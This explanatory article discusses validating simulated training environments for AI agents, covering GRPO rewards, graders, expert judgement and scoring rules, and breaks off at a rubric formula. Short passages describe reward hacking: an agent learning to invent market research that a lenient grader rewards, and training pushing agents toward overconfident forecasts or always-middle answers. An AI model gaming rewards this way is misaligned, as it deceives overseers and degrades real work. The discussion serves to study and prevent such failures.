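# Validating simulated training environments for tasks without clear success measures

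## What these environments are and what validating one means

A simulated training environment is software in which an AI agent practises a job. The agent acts, sees the results, and receives a reward, a number that training pushes the agent to increase. The technology company Turing, for example, created Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer with financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, workplace disputes and office gossip. According to the radio station WOWO's summary of a report in The Atlantic, Cirrus Sleep's employees have salaries and personal lives, and they regularly burn out. The same report describes a simulated wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. An agent can work through the file without risk to a client.

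Former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants write many of these scenarios. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco startup that pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, in fields such as accounting, customer support and healthcare administration. Other developers have AI models do most of the building. The *MiMo-V2.6* technical report (2026) describes agents that plan a workplace, generate its files and fill its databases, producing thousands of environments.

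Every simulated training environment contains someone's account of how a job works and what doing it well looks like. Validating the environment means gathering evidence that this account is good enough for the intended use.

### One training episode

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, describes one such environment in unusual detail in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The agent handles customer support for Corecraft Computers, a fictional online retailer of PC parts. Each episode starts with a fresh copy of the company's more than 2,500 linked records, which include customers, orders, warranties and promotions. Some records are deliberately incomplete or contradictory. The agent gets a request, such as checking whether the parts in an order fit together, and has 23 software tools for tasks such as searching orders, testing a build for compatibility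 or processing a return. Processing a return changes the records, and later searches show the change. The episode ends when the agent gives its final response.

Many environments also contain simulated people, AI models that play a customer, patient or colleague. Besides supplying dialogue, such a model controls when the agent learns things and sometimes takes actions of its own, as *UserProxyBench* (2026), a test of simulated users, points out. The model can also supply the reward. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, a 2026 paper on training a caregiver agent, a model plays a patient with dementia, and the agent earns reward when the patient's distress and resistance decrease.

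In Corecraft, another AI model, the grader, compares the final response with a rubric, a list of criteria that domain experts wrote for that task. One criterion might be that the response identifies the power supply as too weak for the graphics card. The reward is the share of criteria that the grader marks as met.

The update comes last. For each task the agent makes 16 separate attempts, each in its own copy of the company, and a method named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares the attempts with one another. In the standard form of the method, attempt *i* gets an "advantage" of

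A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is its reward, m the average reward of the group and s the standard deviation. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria and the 16 attempts meet four on average, so that m is 0.5. An attempt that meets six earns 0.75, which is above average, and the update makes the choices in that attempt more likely. An attempt that meets two earns 0.25, and its choices become less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

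Mehta and colleagues ran this loop once through 1,000 tasks with an open-weight model, GLM 4.6. On 150 tasks that the model had not trained on, its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, where a pass means meeting every criterion. That is a large gain for one round of training. But the 150 tasks come from the same fictional shop and use the same kind of rubric, so the result shows mainly that the model got better at Corecraft. (It improved on outside benchmarks too, none of which involves a real customer.)

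### Why a market-entry decision has no such score

When an agent repairs a computer program, automated tests can run the repaired code and check whether it does what it should. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of agent environments, lists such tests as a common check in coding environments and notes that simple matching often fails even for tasks on websites and desktops. Tests can be incomplete, but anyone can run them quickly and get the same result.

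Now suppose the board of Cirrus Sleep asks the agent whether to start selling pillows in Germany. The agent reads the accounts, questions a simulated sales director, negotiates with a simulated distributor and writes a recommendation. What reward should it get?

In a real firm, the profit or loss would take years to appear. By then it would also depend on the exchange rate, a rival's bankruptcy and how well the German office was run, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of the decision's quality. There is also no single right answer to compare the decision with. Entering through a distributor, buying a local brand and waiting a year might all be defensible on the same evidence, and experienced strategists could disagree about which to choose and about what a good recommendation has to take into account.

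This sort of disagreement also arises over much simpler things than grand strategy. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulation, compared human ratings with those of its judge on two simple-sounding qualities, tone and pushback. Weighted kappa, an agreement statistic on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.3 for both. The study therefore kept both ratings out of its main evidence and relied on the length of responses, which a program can count. This was honest research practice, but length would be an absurd reward for training a lawyer's assistant.

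Another difficulty is that a firm that enters Germany never sees what would have happened had it stayed at home. In a simulation, one can reset Cirrus Sleep and run the same three years twice, once with German sales and once without. Both results depend on what somebody (or some model) assumed about German pillow buyers. The comparison therefore shows which choice is better only if those assumptions hold, and a strategist would want to argue about them. In a standard tutorial, *Verification and validation of simulation models*, Robert Sargent (2013) makes the general point that when experiments on a system are impossible or too expensive, theories about it cannot be validated and are only proposals. He allows modellers to build on such proposals, but they remain untested.

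Developers often respond by choosing tasks whose answers they can check. *MiMo-V2.6* looks for tasks with verifiable outcomes, and Mehta and colleagues want criteria that are granular and objective. This is sensible for much office work. In the German case, it would mean grading whether the agent used the correct tax rate and added up the shipping costs, but not whether going to Germany was wise.

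### Verification and validation

People who build simulations of factories, queues and battles distinguish verification from validation. Verification, in the wording of Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, concerns whether the programmed model behaves as its users believe it does. Validation concerns whether the model adequately represents the real system for the model's purpose. The field took a long time to settle on these definitions, which Sargent and Balci trace to a 1968 paper. They also describe a 1966 textbook that treated validation in a chapter called "The Problem of Verification". AI researchers call a task "verifiable" when a grader can check the agent's answer, even if nobody has verified or validated the simulation in which the task takes place.

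Verifying the German distributor means checking that stock falls when it places an order and that it holds to the lowest price its instructions allow. Validating it requires finding out whether real distributors bargain that way. A simulated distributor that is instructed to accept any first offer, and does so, passes verification but would teach an agent that negotiating consists of naming a price. *UserProxyBench* makes the same distinction. It measures whether simulated users follow their instructions, which it calls "functional fidelity", and does not claim to measure human realism.

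Sargent's fuller definition of validation requires that a model "possesses a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application". A simulation is therefore valid only for a particular use, and people who want to answer several questions with it have to establish its validity for each. The definition also means somebody has to decide how much accuracy is enough, preferably before building starts. This is straightforward for a simulated queue, where one can require the average waiting time to be right to within a minute. It is much harder to say how much error is tolerable in a distributor's willingness to walk away from a deal. Sargent warns that accuracy under many tested conditions does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere, which matters for an agent that will try things its designers never thought of.

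### Good enough to train on, good enough to measure with

According to Stanciuc, AI labs use Plato's simulated jobs both to train and to test agents. Training and testing are different purposes in Sargent's sense, and an environment can be suitable for only one of them.

In GRPO, a grader can give every attempt the wrong score without changing what the agent learns. If a generous grader adds 0.1 to every reward, the group's average also rises by 0.1, so every advantage stays the same and the agent learns what it would have learned from an accurate grader (provided that no reward hits the maximum). For training, a grader mostly has to rank better attempts above worse ones.

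Simulated people may also be more useful for training an agent than for measuring its performance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models playing customers with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative and more uniform, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less when things went wrong. An agent could plausibly still learn from them to look up an order before answering a question about it, but its success rate with them would poorly predict its success with the public. Comparing two tests could also mislead if different models played the customers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that swapping one customer model for another changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks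 and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so no single adjustment would correct the scores.

An environment can also be good for measuring agents but bad for training them. Corecraft's strict pass mark, which requires every criterion to be met, is reasonable to report to a company that wants complete answers. It would often be useless as a reward, because on a hard task all 16 attempts would fail and the agent would learn nothing. This is presumably why Mehta and colleagues train on the share of criteria met and report the strict pass rate.

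Suppose a grader judges nearly all market-entry recommendations correctly but gives high scores to invented market research. If few agents invent research, a test that uses this grader gives almost the right results. But training repeats the task many times and reinforces whatever scores well, so an agent that happens to invent research once will tend to do it more often, which researchers call reward hacking. A grader can therefore be accurate on ordinary work and still be unsafe to use in training.

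Training and testing also place different practical demands on an environment. The *MiMo-V2.6* environments have to run locally and reset easily because large-scale training needs an enormous number of attempts, and their designers describe balancing realism against these requirements. A test that runs only a few hundred times could use real people to play the distributor and sales director.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

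The vocabulary for validating scores, as opposed to simulations, comes from psychological testing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies it to AI agents, and the German pillow decision can illustrate all of it.

Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the work. If every market-entry scenario supplies complete and honest financial accounts, the tasks leave out a large part of a strategist's job, which is noticing what is missing from the figures and asking for it.

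Criterion validity is the extent to which scores correlate with an outside measure of real performance. Establishing it for Cirrus Sleep would require checking whether agents that score well there also give advice that helps real firms more, or at least advice that proven strategists prefer when they do not know its source.

A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. A score called "strategic judgement" should rise and fall with other measures of judgement and should not depend on the recommendation's length or polish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists fluency and verbosity as ways in which AI can raise a score without any gain in the underlying skill. Caban treats coverage and outside criteria as part of the evidence for construct validity, which seems right because a score that fails on either is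 hard to defend as a measure of judgement.

The outside criterion is the hardest of these to supply. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence on a different subject, dropped criterion validity from its assessment because no accepted gold standard existed. Doing the same for strategy work would be rather dangerous, because an environment without an outside criterion can only show that the agent satisfies the people who designed the environment. Partial substitutes exist. For example, the researchers who trained the dementia caregiver tested whether improvement in the simulated patient predicted independent judgements of care quality. Those judgements are still opinions, but they are separate from the reward.

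### Tasks, world and grader

The tasks, the simulated world and the grader can each have faults, and Caban gives evidence of all three. In one study he cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test, which is a fault in the tasks. The same study found that AI graders made arithmetic errors. The 9-point difference between simulated customers is a fault in the simulated world.

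Caban also proposes that the faults multiply. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the shares of validity that survive in the tasks, the simulation and the grading, then the validity of the whole is at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃. With losses of 30%, 20% and 25%, that leaves 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. He presents this as a heuristic, but the number deserves even less weight than that suggests, because it is unclear what 70% validity would mean for a set of strategy scenarios, and Caban could not put a figure on the grading in any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined. Sargent (2005), in *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, had already objected to adding up validity scores for simulations, because subjective scores come to look objective and a model with a serious defect can still pass.

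The reasoning behind the formula is sounder than the formula itself, because good work on one part does not make up for a flaw in another. If the simulated distributor always gives in, five graders may all agree that the agent negotiated well, but they are judging a negotiation that would not have happened with a real distributor. Caban concludes that the tasks need checking before agreement between graders can mean anything. The simulated world needs checking first too.

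## Deciding whether experts can set the standard

A company that builds a market-entry environment will usually hire strategists, ask them what a good recommendation looks like, and turn their answers into scenarios and rubrics. This makes sense only if strategists are good at choosing markets. In some professions, experienced, highly regarded people do no better than a simple rule, and an agent trained to imitate them would learn both their mistakes and their confidence. So a developer first has to decide whether the domain has experts whose performance is worth copying.

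### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert judgment when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, then learned from the training school's results that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

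"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" concludes that skilled intuition requires a regular setting, where observable cues reliably predict what happens next, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and researchers who questioned them about particular cases found cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders lack a regular setting, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict it.

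A regular setting can still involve a lot of luck. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular because the best moves reliably improve the odds, and market entry may be regular in the same sense. But a poker player sees thousands of hands, while a strategist might advise on a dozen market entries in a career and learn how each one went only years later, if at all. So even if the decision about selling pillows in Germany belongs to a regular setting, strategists probably get too little feedback to learn to make it well.

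A simulation gives quick feedback, but the feedback is only as good as its designers' assumptions. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to spot patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he gave them the disease and got quick, clear but misleading feedback that he had been right. If strategists write simulated customers who behave as they expect, the environment will confirm the strategists' beliefs in much the same way.

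In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, his review found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Most of the professions that did badly have to judge what people will do, as a strategist does, whereas a grain inspector judges something that doesn't change during the inspection.

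Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts perform well and one of professions whose experts perform poorly. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. A developer should therefore ask whether strategists are good at estimating German demand, or at telling when a distributor is bluffing, instead of asking whether they are experts in general. Asking the strategists themselves will not help much, because people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, and weak information can still be consistent.

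### What keeping score revealed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts in a field that resembles strategy. For almost 20 years he collected political and economic forecasts from economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The Long Now Foundation (2007) puts the total at 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts. (WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, presumably because each question had three possible outcomes and somebody counted each probability.)

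*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, describes how Tetlock tested experts' forecasts. He might ask whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among the three outcomes. Tetlock then scored calibration, which is high if events that an expert rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and discrimination, which is high if the expert gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

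The average expert barely beat a forecaster who gives every outcome an equal chance, and did worse than simple rules that predict more of the same. Accuracy varied with style of thinking, but did not improve with years of experience or when experts made forecasts in their own field. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), which contains an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes the more accurate group, the "foxes", as people who drew on many sources and often said "however". The less accurate group, the "hedgehogs", applied one big idea everywhere and were much more confident.

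Experts do know something, although people often cite these results as proof that they don't. Berkeley undergraduates answered the same kinds of questions and did far worse than the experts. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that hard questions with only a few sensible answers make random guessing look better than it is. Simple extrapolation is a fairer comparison, and the experts did worse than that too.

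Expertise seems to help with some long-term political forecasts, so Kahneman and Klein's conclusion from Tetlock's study that such forecasting is impossible now looks too strong. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. They used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 on which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. Specialists in border changes and secession did no better than others in their own subject, at 0.097 against 0.092. The samples were small (4 proliferation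 specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997), and only three countries changed their nuclear status, but expertise helped with only one of these two neighbouring topics.

Scoring in later forecasting tournaments found skilled people whom nobody could have picked out by their job titles. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency had teams compete on hundreds of questions about world events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, gathered thousands of online volunteers. Each year it picked out the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, according to Longterm Wiki. If luck alone had decided the ranking, about 2% would have done so. The project placed superforecasters in elite teams, which may explain some of the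 persistence, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports high accuracy two years running across hundreds of questions.

Skilled amateurs don't necessarily forecast better than specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the research consultancy Arb (2022), examined the popular claim that superforecasters outperform intelligence analysts by 30%. It traced the figure to a forecasting project's best method of combining forecasts, which also drew on ordinary volunteers. When both sides used prediction markets, they did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions and found nearly identical accuracy.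 Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a rule that extended the current trend.

The same tournament also showed that a good record on one kind of question may be little evidence of good judgement on another. Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on risks by 2100, so it could not show whose long-term views to trust. A strategist who predicts next quarter's sales well has likewise not yet shown good judgement about entering Germany. That decision also depends on a conditional forecast of what would happen if the firm acted, which is harder to make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) notes that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute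 tested them about a year earlier.

### Judging experts without right answers

For work whose outcomes come too late or settle too little, Weiss and Shanteau, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS. An expert should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case on different days. The index divides the first quantity by the second:

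CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Suppose two strategists, Ann and Ben, rate three markets for the pillow company on a scale from 0 to 10, then rate them again a month later without seeing their earlier ratings.

| Market | Ann | Ann, a month later | Ben | Ben, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Poland | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

For *k* cases, each rated *n* times, the usual calculation is

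discrimination = n × Σ(mᵢ − m)² / (k − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)² / (k(n − 1))

where xᵢⱼ is a single rating, mᵢ the judge's average for case *i* and m the judge's average overall. Ann's averages for the three markets are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, and her overall average is 5.5. Her discrimination is 2 × (9 + 0 + 9) / 2 = 18. Each of her six ratings is 0.5 away from her average for that market, so her inconsistency is 6 × 0.25 / 3 = 0.5, and her CWS is 36. Ben's averages are 6, 5 and 4, which gives a discrimination of 2. His ratings are all 2 points from his averages, so his inconsistency is 6 × 4 / 3 = 8, and his CWS is 0.25. Over enough cases, someone who answered at random would score around 1.

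Subtracting each of Ann's ratings from 10 makes Japan her favourite and Germany her last choice, but her CWS is still 36. A strategist who rated countries by their position in the alphabet would score even higher. The index can therefore show that Ben's ratings are too erratic to copy, but not that Ann's are right.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested how much this matters on tasks that do have right answers. They ranked 20 students on hard mental arithmetic, once by CWS and once by accuracy, and the rankings correlated at 0.46. For 12 golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68, even though the CWS calculation used only how far each ball travelled, not where the target was. These results are respectable for an index that uses no right answers, but with a correlation of 0.46, many people could be consistent and still wrong.

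Inconsistency makes experts' judgements less accurate, though. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from test profiles. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because a formula always gives the same answer for the same profile.

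Strategy work also makes the index hard to apply. Ann will remember a pillow company that wants to enter Germany when she sees it again. A developer could disguise the repeat as a mattress company entering Austria, but a different rating might reflect good judgement about Austria. Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, make the more general criticism that CWS has no theory of when two real-world problems are similar enough to compare. CWS suits small judgements that recur, such as whether a distributor's offer is serious, much better than whole strategies.

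### What agreement is worth

Developers more often rely on agreement among experts. If eight out of ten strategists favour Germany, the environment rewards choosing Germany. Weiss and colleagues tested this approach too, ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer. It did better than CWS, correlating with accuracy at 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf. They recommend it for tasks that people do reasonably well, but the developer is still trying to find out whether strategists do theirs reasonably well.

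A little algebra shows when agreement misleads. Suppose each strategist's estimate of German sales misses the truth by a shared error *b* plus an independent personal error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of *n* strategists is

b² + σ²/n

If *b* is 20,000 pillows and σ is 10,000, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is about 22,000 pillows for one strategist and about 20,000 for the average of ten, so hiring nine more strategists hardly helps. The shared error moves all their estimates in the same direction, so the estimates will also lie fairly close together. The developer then sees a reassuring consensus, and an agreement statistic cannot detect the shared error.

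Strategists who learned the same frameworks at the same few firms will tend to overlook the same things. Quite different groups can also share assumptions that lead them to the same errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, combining forecasts usually improved accuracy a great deal, but averaging the forecasts of superforecasters and domain experts would not have fixed two errors that both groups made. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, but AI did reach that level. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be far cheaper in 2024 than it turned out to be.

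When groups disagree, the choice of panel can determine the answer in advance. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, and neither group changed the other's views much. A developer who consulted only the specialists would have set a different standard from one who consulted only the superforecasters, and either might never have learned of the disagreement.

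Reputation has a similar weakness because it is largely agreement about who the experts are. Researchers who study fire commanders often let colleagues identify the experts, which is reasonable because colleagues can see how far a fire spread. A strategist's colleagues, however, may see only the presentation and not how the strategy turned out. Agreement among strategists is stronger evidence if they trained in different traditions, answered separately before any discussion, and also agreed on the right answers to questions that have since been settled.

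### Choosing a standard

Copying experienced practitioners is reasonable where the work is predictable and mistakes show up quickly. Someone who has built computers for years knows whether a power supply can run a graphics card, because a machine with too weak a supply fails. A developer can test a sample of the practitioners' answers and will seldom need to do much more.

Where practitioners vary a lot, the developer can restrict the panel to people with a measured record. Atanasov (2023) reports that the skill of the people in a forecasting crowd may matter more than the method of combining their answers. The record has to cover the kind of judgement that the environment will reward. The experts should also do better than a simple rule, and if the rule does better, it should set the standard instead. Experts often fail this test. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in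 psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference.

A third possibility is to break the task into parts and train on those that someone can score. In the German case, these might include first-year sales and whether the distributor renews its contract. But good answers to the parts do not guarantee a good answer to the whole. Collins describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked experts about the break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as many detailed scenarios. The probabilities for the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were less accurate than before the split. A developer who trains on parts therefore needs to test separately how well the agent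 combines them.

For some decisions, it is better not to train yet. The German decision as a whole is probably one of them, unless the developer can find strategists who have made many similar decisions and kept a record of them. Few strategists have such a record, but a firm can start one now by having its strategists write down probabilities before each market entry and scoring them as the results come in.

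## Specifying correct behaviour without a single right answer

Even if a developer finds strategists worth copying, someone still has to turn the strategists' idea of a good recommendation into a score. Several scoring methods are possible, and they can rank the same recommendations differently. The German decision illustrates these differences well, though it may be a poor candidate for training.

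Suppose the agent recommends that Cirrus Sleep sell through a German distributor in one attempt, buy a German pillow brand in another, and wait a year in a third.

### Profit inside the simulation

The most obvious approach is to run the simulation for the following three years and reward the agent with the profit, perhaps rescaled. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose profit depends only on whether German demand is strong or weak. The figures below are in millions of euros, and the last three columns give the average profit under different assumptions about the chance of strong demand.

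| Recommendation | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average, 70% chance of strong | Average, 50% | Average, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | 5 | −1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Buy a brand | 10 | −8 | 4.6 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Wait | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If strong and weak demand are equally likely, the distributor does best on average, so a sensible board might well choose it. In hindsight that choice will look wrong either way, because buying earns the most if demand is strong and waiting does best if demand is weak.

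People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result, a problem psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including one to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

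Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of the quality of a decision. If nobody knows what the physician knew, a death is some reason to suspect a bad decision. This reasoning hardly applies in a simulation, because the developer has a log of everything the agent read. A human or AI grader should therefore judge the quality of a recommendation before learning what happened over the three years.

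Someone can also learn the odds from the outcomes of many similar decisions, and a profit reward relies on this. In some runs the wrong choice will earn more through luck, but the developer can simulate the three years many times and use the average profit. The typical error in the average profit from buying a brand is about €0.8 million with 100 runs and about €0.08 million with 10,000.

That removes the effect of luck, but the reward now depends wholly on the simulation's assumptions about cause and effect. If the designers assumed a 70% chance of strong demand, the agent learns to buy brands. At 50% it learns to use distributors, and at 20% it learns to wait. More runs can't show whether the assumption is right, because every run uses it. Average profit also doesn't reflect the possibility that an €8 million loss might bankrupt the company.

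Simulated profit is a good reward where people understand how decisions affect profit and can check the simulation against records, as in scheduling deliveries or deciding how many pillows to keep in a warehouse. If the task is deciding whether to enter the German market, an agent rewarded this way mostly learns what the designers believe about that market.

### Forecasts of real events

A developer can avoid relying on the simulation by asking the agent for forecasts and scoring them against real events. Cirrus Sleep is fictional, so nobody can ever observe its German sales, but the agent could forecast whether German spending on furniture will rise next year or whether a real competitor will open shops there. The reward could be 1 minus the Brier score from the previous section:

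reward = 1 − (f − x)²

where f is again the forecast and x the result (1 or 0).

This formula rewards honesty. If an event really has probability p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when f equals p. Exaggerating and hedging both worsen its expected score.

Training can undo this property, however. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and that half of the attempts in a GRPO group forecast 70% while the other half forecast 80%. If the event happens, the 70% forecasts earn 0.91 and the 80% forecasts earn 0.96. If it doesn't, they earn 0.51 and 0.36. The 70% forecast therefore earns more on average, 0.79 against 0.78, as it should. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which here turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The 80%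 forecast then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, and the agent learns to be overconfident. Leaving out the division fixes this, so a developer who uses the Brier score has to check the training method as well as the formula.

Forecasts suit questions whose answers will soon be known and undisputed. Questions about past events give faster feedback, but the outcomes may already be in the model's training data. Forecasts of what each option would earn are harder to score, because the firm can try only one option. Forecasting is also only part of making a good decision. An agent could estimate German demand perfectly and still recommend a purchase that Cirrus Sleep can't afford.

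### Credit from a panel

Medical schools have long had to grade judgement in cases where good doctors disagree. One of their methods is the script concordance test, which *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends for ambiguous situations that ordinary exams measure badly. In an example from *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), a 63-year-old woman has weakness on her left side. The doctor suspects a stroke, then learns that she uses an oestrogen cream every day. The student rates how this changes the stroke hypothesis on a scale from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (certain or almost certain).

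A panel of experts has already answered the same question. The most popular answer earns full credit, and any other answer *a* earns

credit = nₐ / n_max

where nₐ is the number of experts who chose it and n_max is the number who chose the most popular one.

The same rule can score whole decisions. If six of ten strategists favour the distributor, three favour waiting and one favours buying a brand, those recommendations earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 respectively. This seems fairer than marking waiting as wrong, since an option that three experienced strategists chose is unlikely to be unreasonable.

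Chance can distort the scores from a small panel, though. If the profession as a whole were evenly split between two options, about a third of ten-member panels would still divide 7–3 or more unevenly, and the less popular option would earn 0.43 or less when it should earn 1. Lubarsky and colleagues put the minimum for an important exam at 15 panel members and warn that scores become much less reliable below 10.

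Panel credit suits small questions that many qualified people can answer independently, such as whether a distributor's late reply makes a deal less likely. On larger questions, it has the same weaknesses as other measures based on agreement. It also gives no credit for answers that nobody on the panel thought of, so an agent with a better idea than all ten strategists scores zero.

### Why the middle answer pays

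*Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) argues that the partial credit in this scoring method makes the answer key logically inconsistent. If a panel splits between "more likely" and "less likely", for example, the key rewards two contradictory answers. The paper also argues that studies of the test's reliability had generally ignored how much the results would change with a different panel, or with the same panel on another day.

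Their most damaging finding was that extreme answers earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. Part of the reason is that the scale stops at −2 and +2, so when experts disagree about strong evidence, their answers can spread only towards the middle. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed an earlier test and found that students could greatly raise their scores by never choosing an extreme. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the students who took the test properly. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that this kind of scoring "cannot be recommended".

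Lubarsky and colleagues replied that this result came from one test with a panel of only eight. They worked out what the same trick would have earned on three tests with panels of 16 to 42 experts:

| Test | Average of real examinees | Always answering 0 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

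Always answering 0 no longer beats most examinees, so the original result was probably an extreme case. But it still scores far better than guessing, and on the radiation oncology test it matched the medical students' average of 51.6. Lubarsky and colleagues accept that this is a serious threat to the test, although they found no sign that real examinees used this strategy.

That last point should give a developer little reassurance. A student who sits the test once may never notice the pattern, but training reinforces whatever earns more credit. It would push an agent that starts out knowing little about a subject towards 0, and a strategist that never regards any news as decisive is of little use when the distributor turns out to be insolvent.

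One remedy is to remove questions whose most popular answer is 0. In the radiation oncology test, cutting them from 24% of the questions to under 7% left the trick scoring more than two standard deviations below the average. But the test then no longer properly checks whether someone can recognise irrelevant information. *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing* suggests balancing questions with extreme and middle answers instead. In 2012, avoiding extreme answers would have raised third-year students' average from 50.2% to 55.6%. After examiners balanced the questions, it would have lowered the average from 57.4% to 46.7%. Balancing seems better for training, because an agent has to learn when new information is irrelevant as well as when it is decisive.

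### Weighted rubrics

A rubric gives credit for features of a good answer, so the developer doesn't have to decide which answer is right. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general formula:

reward = Σ wₖ sₖ

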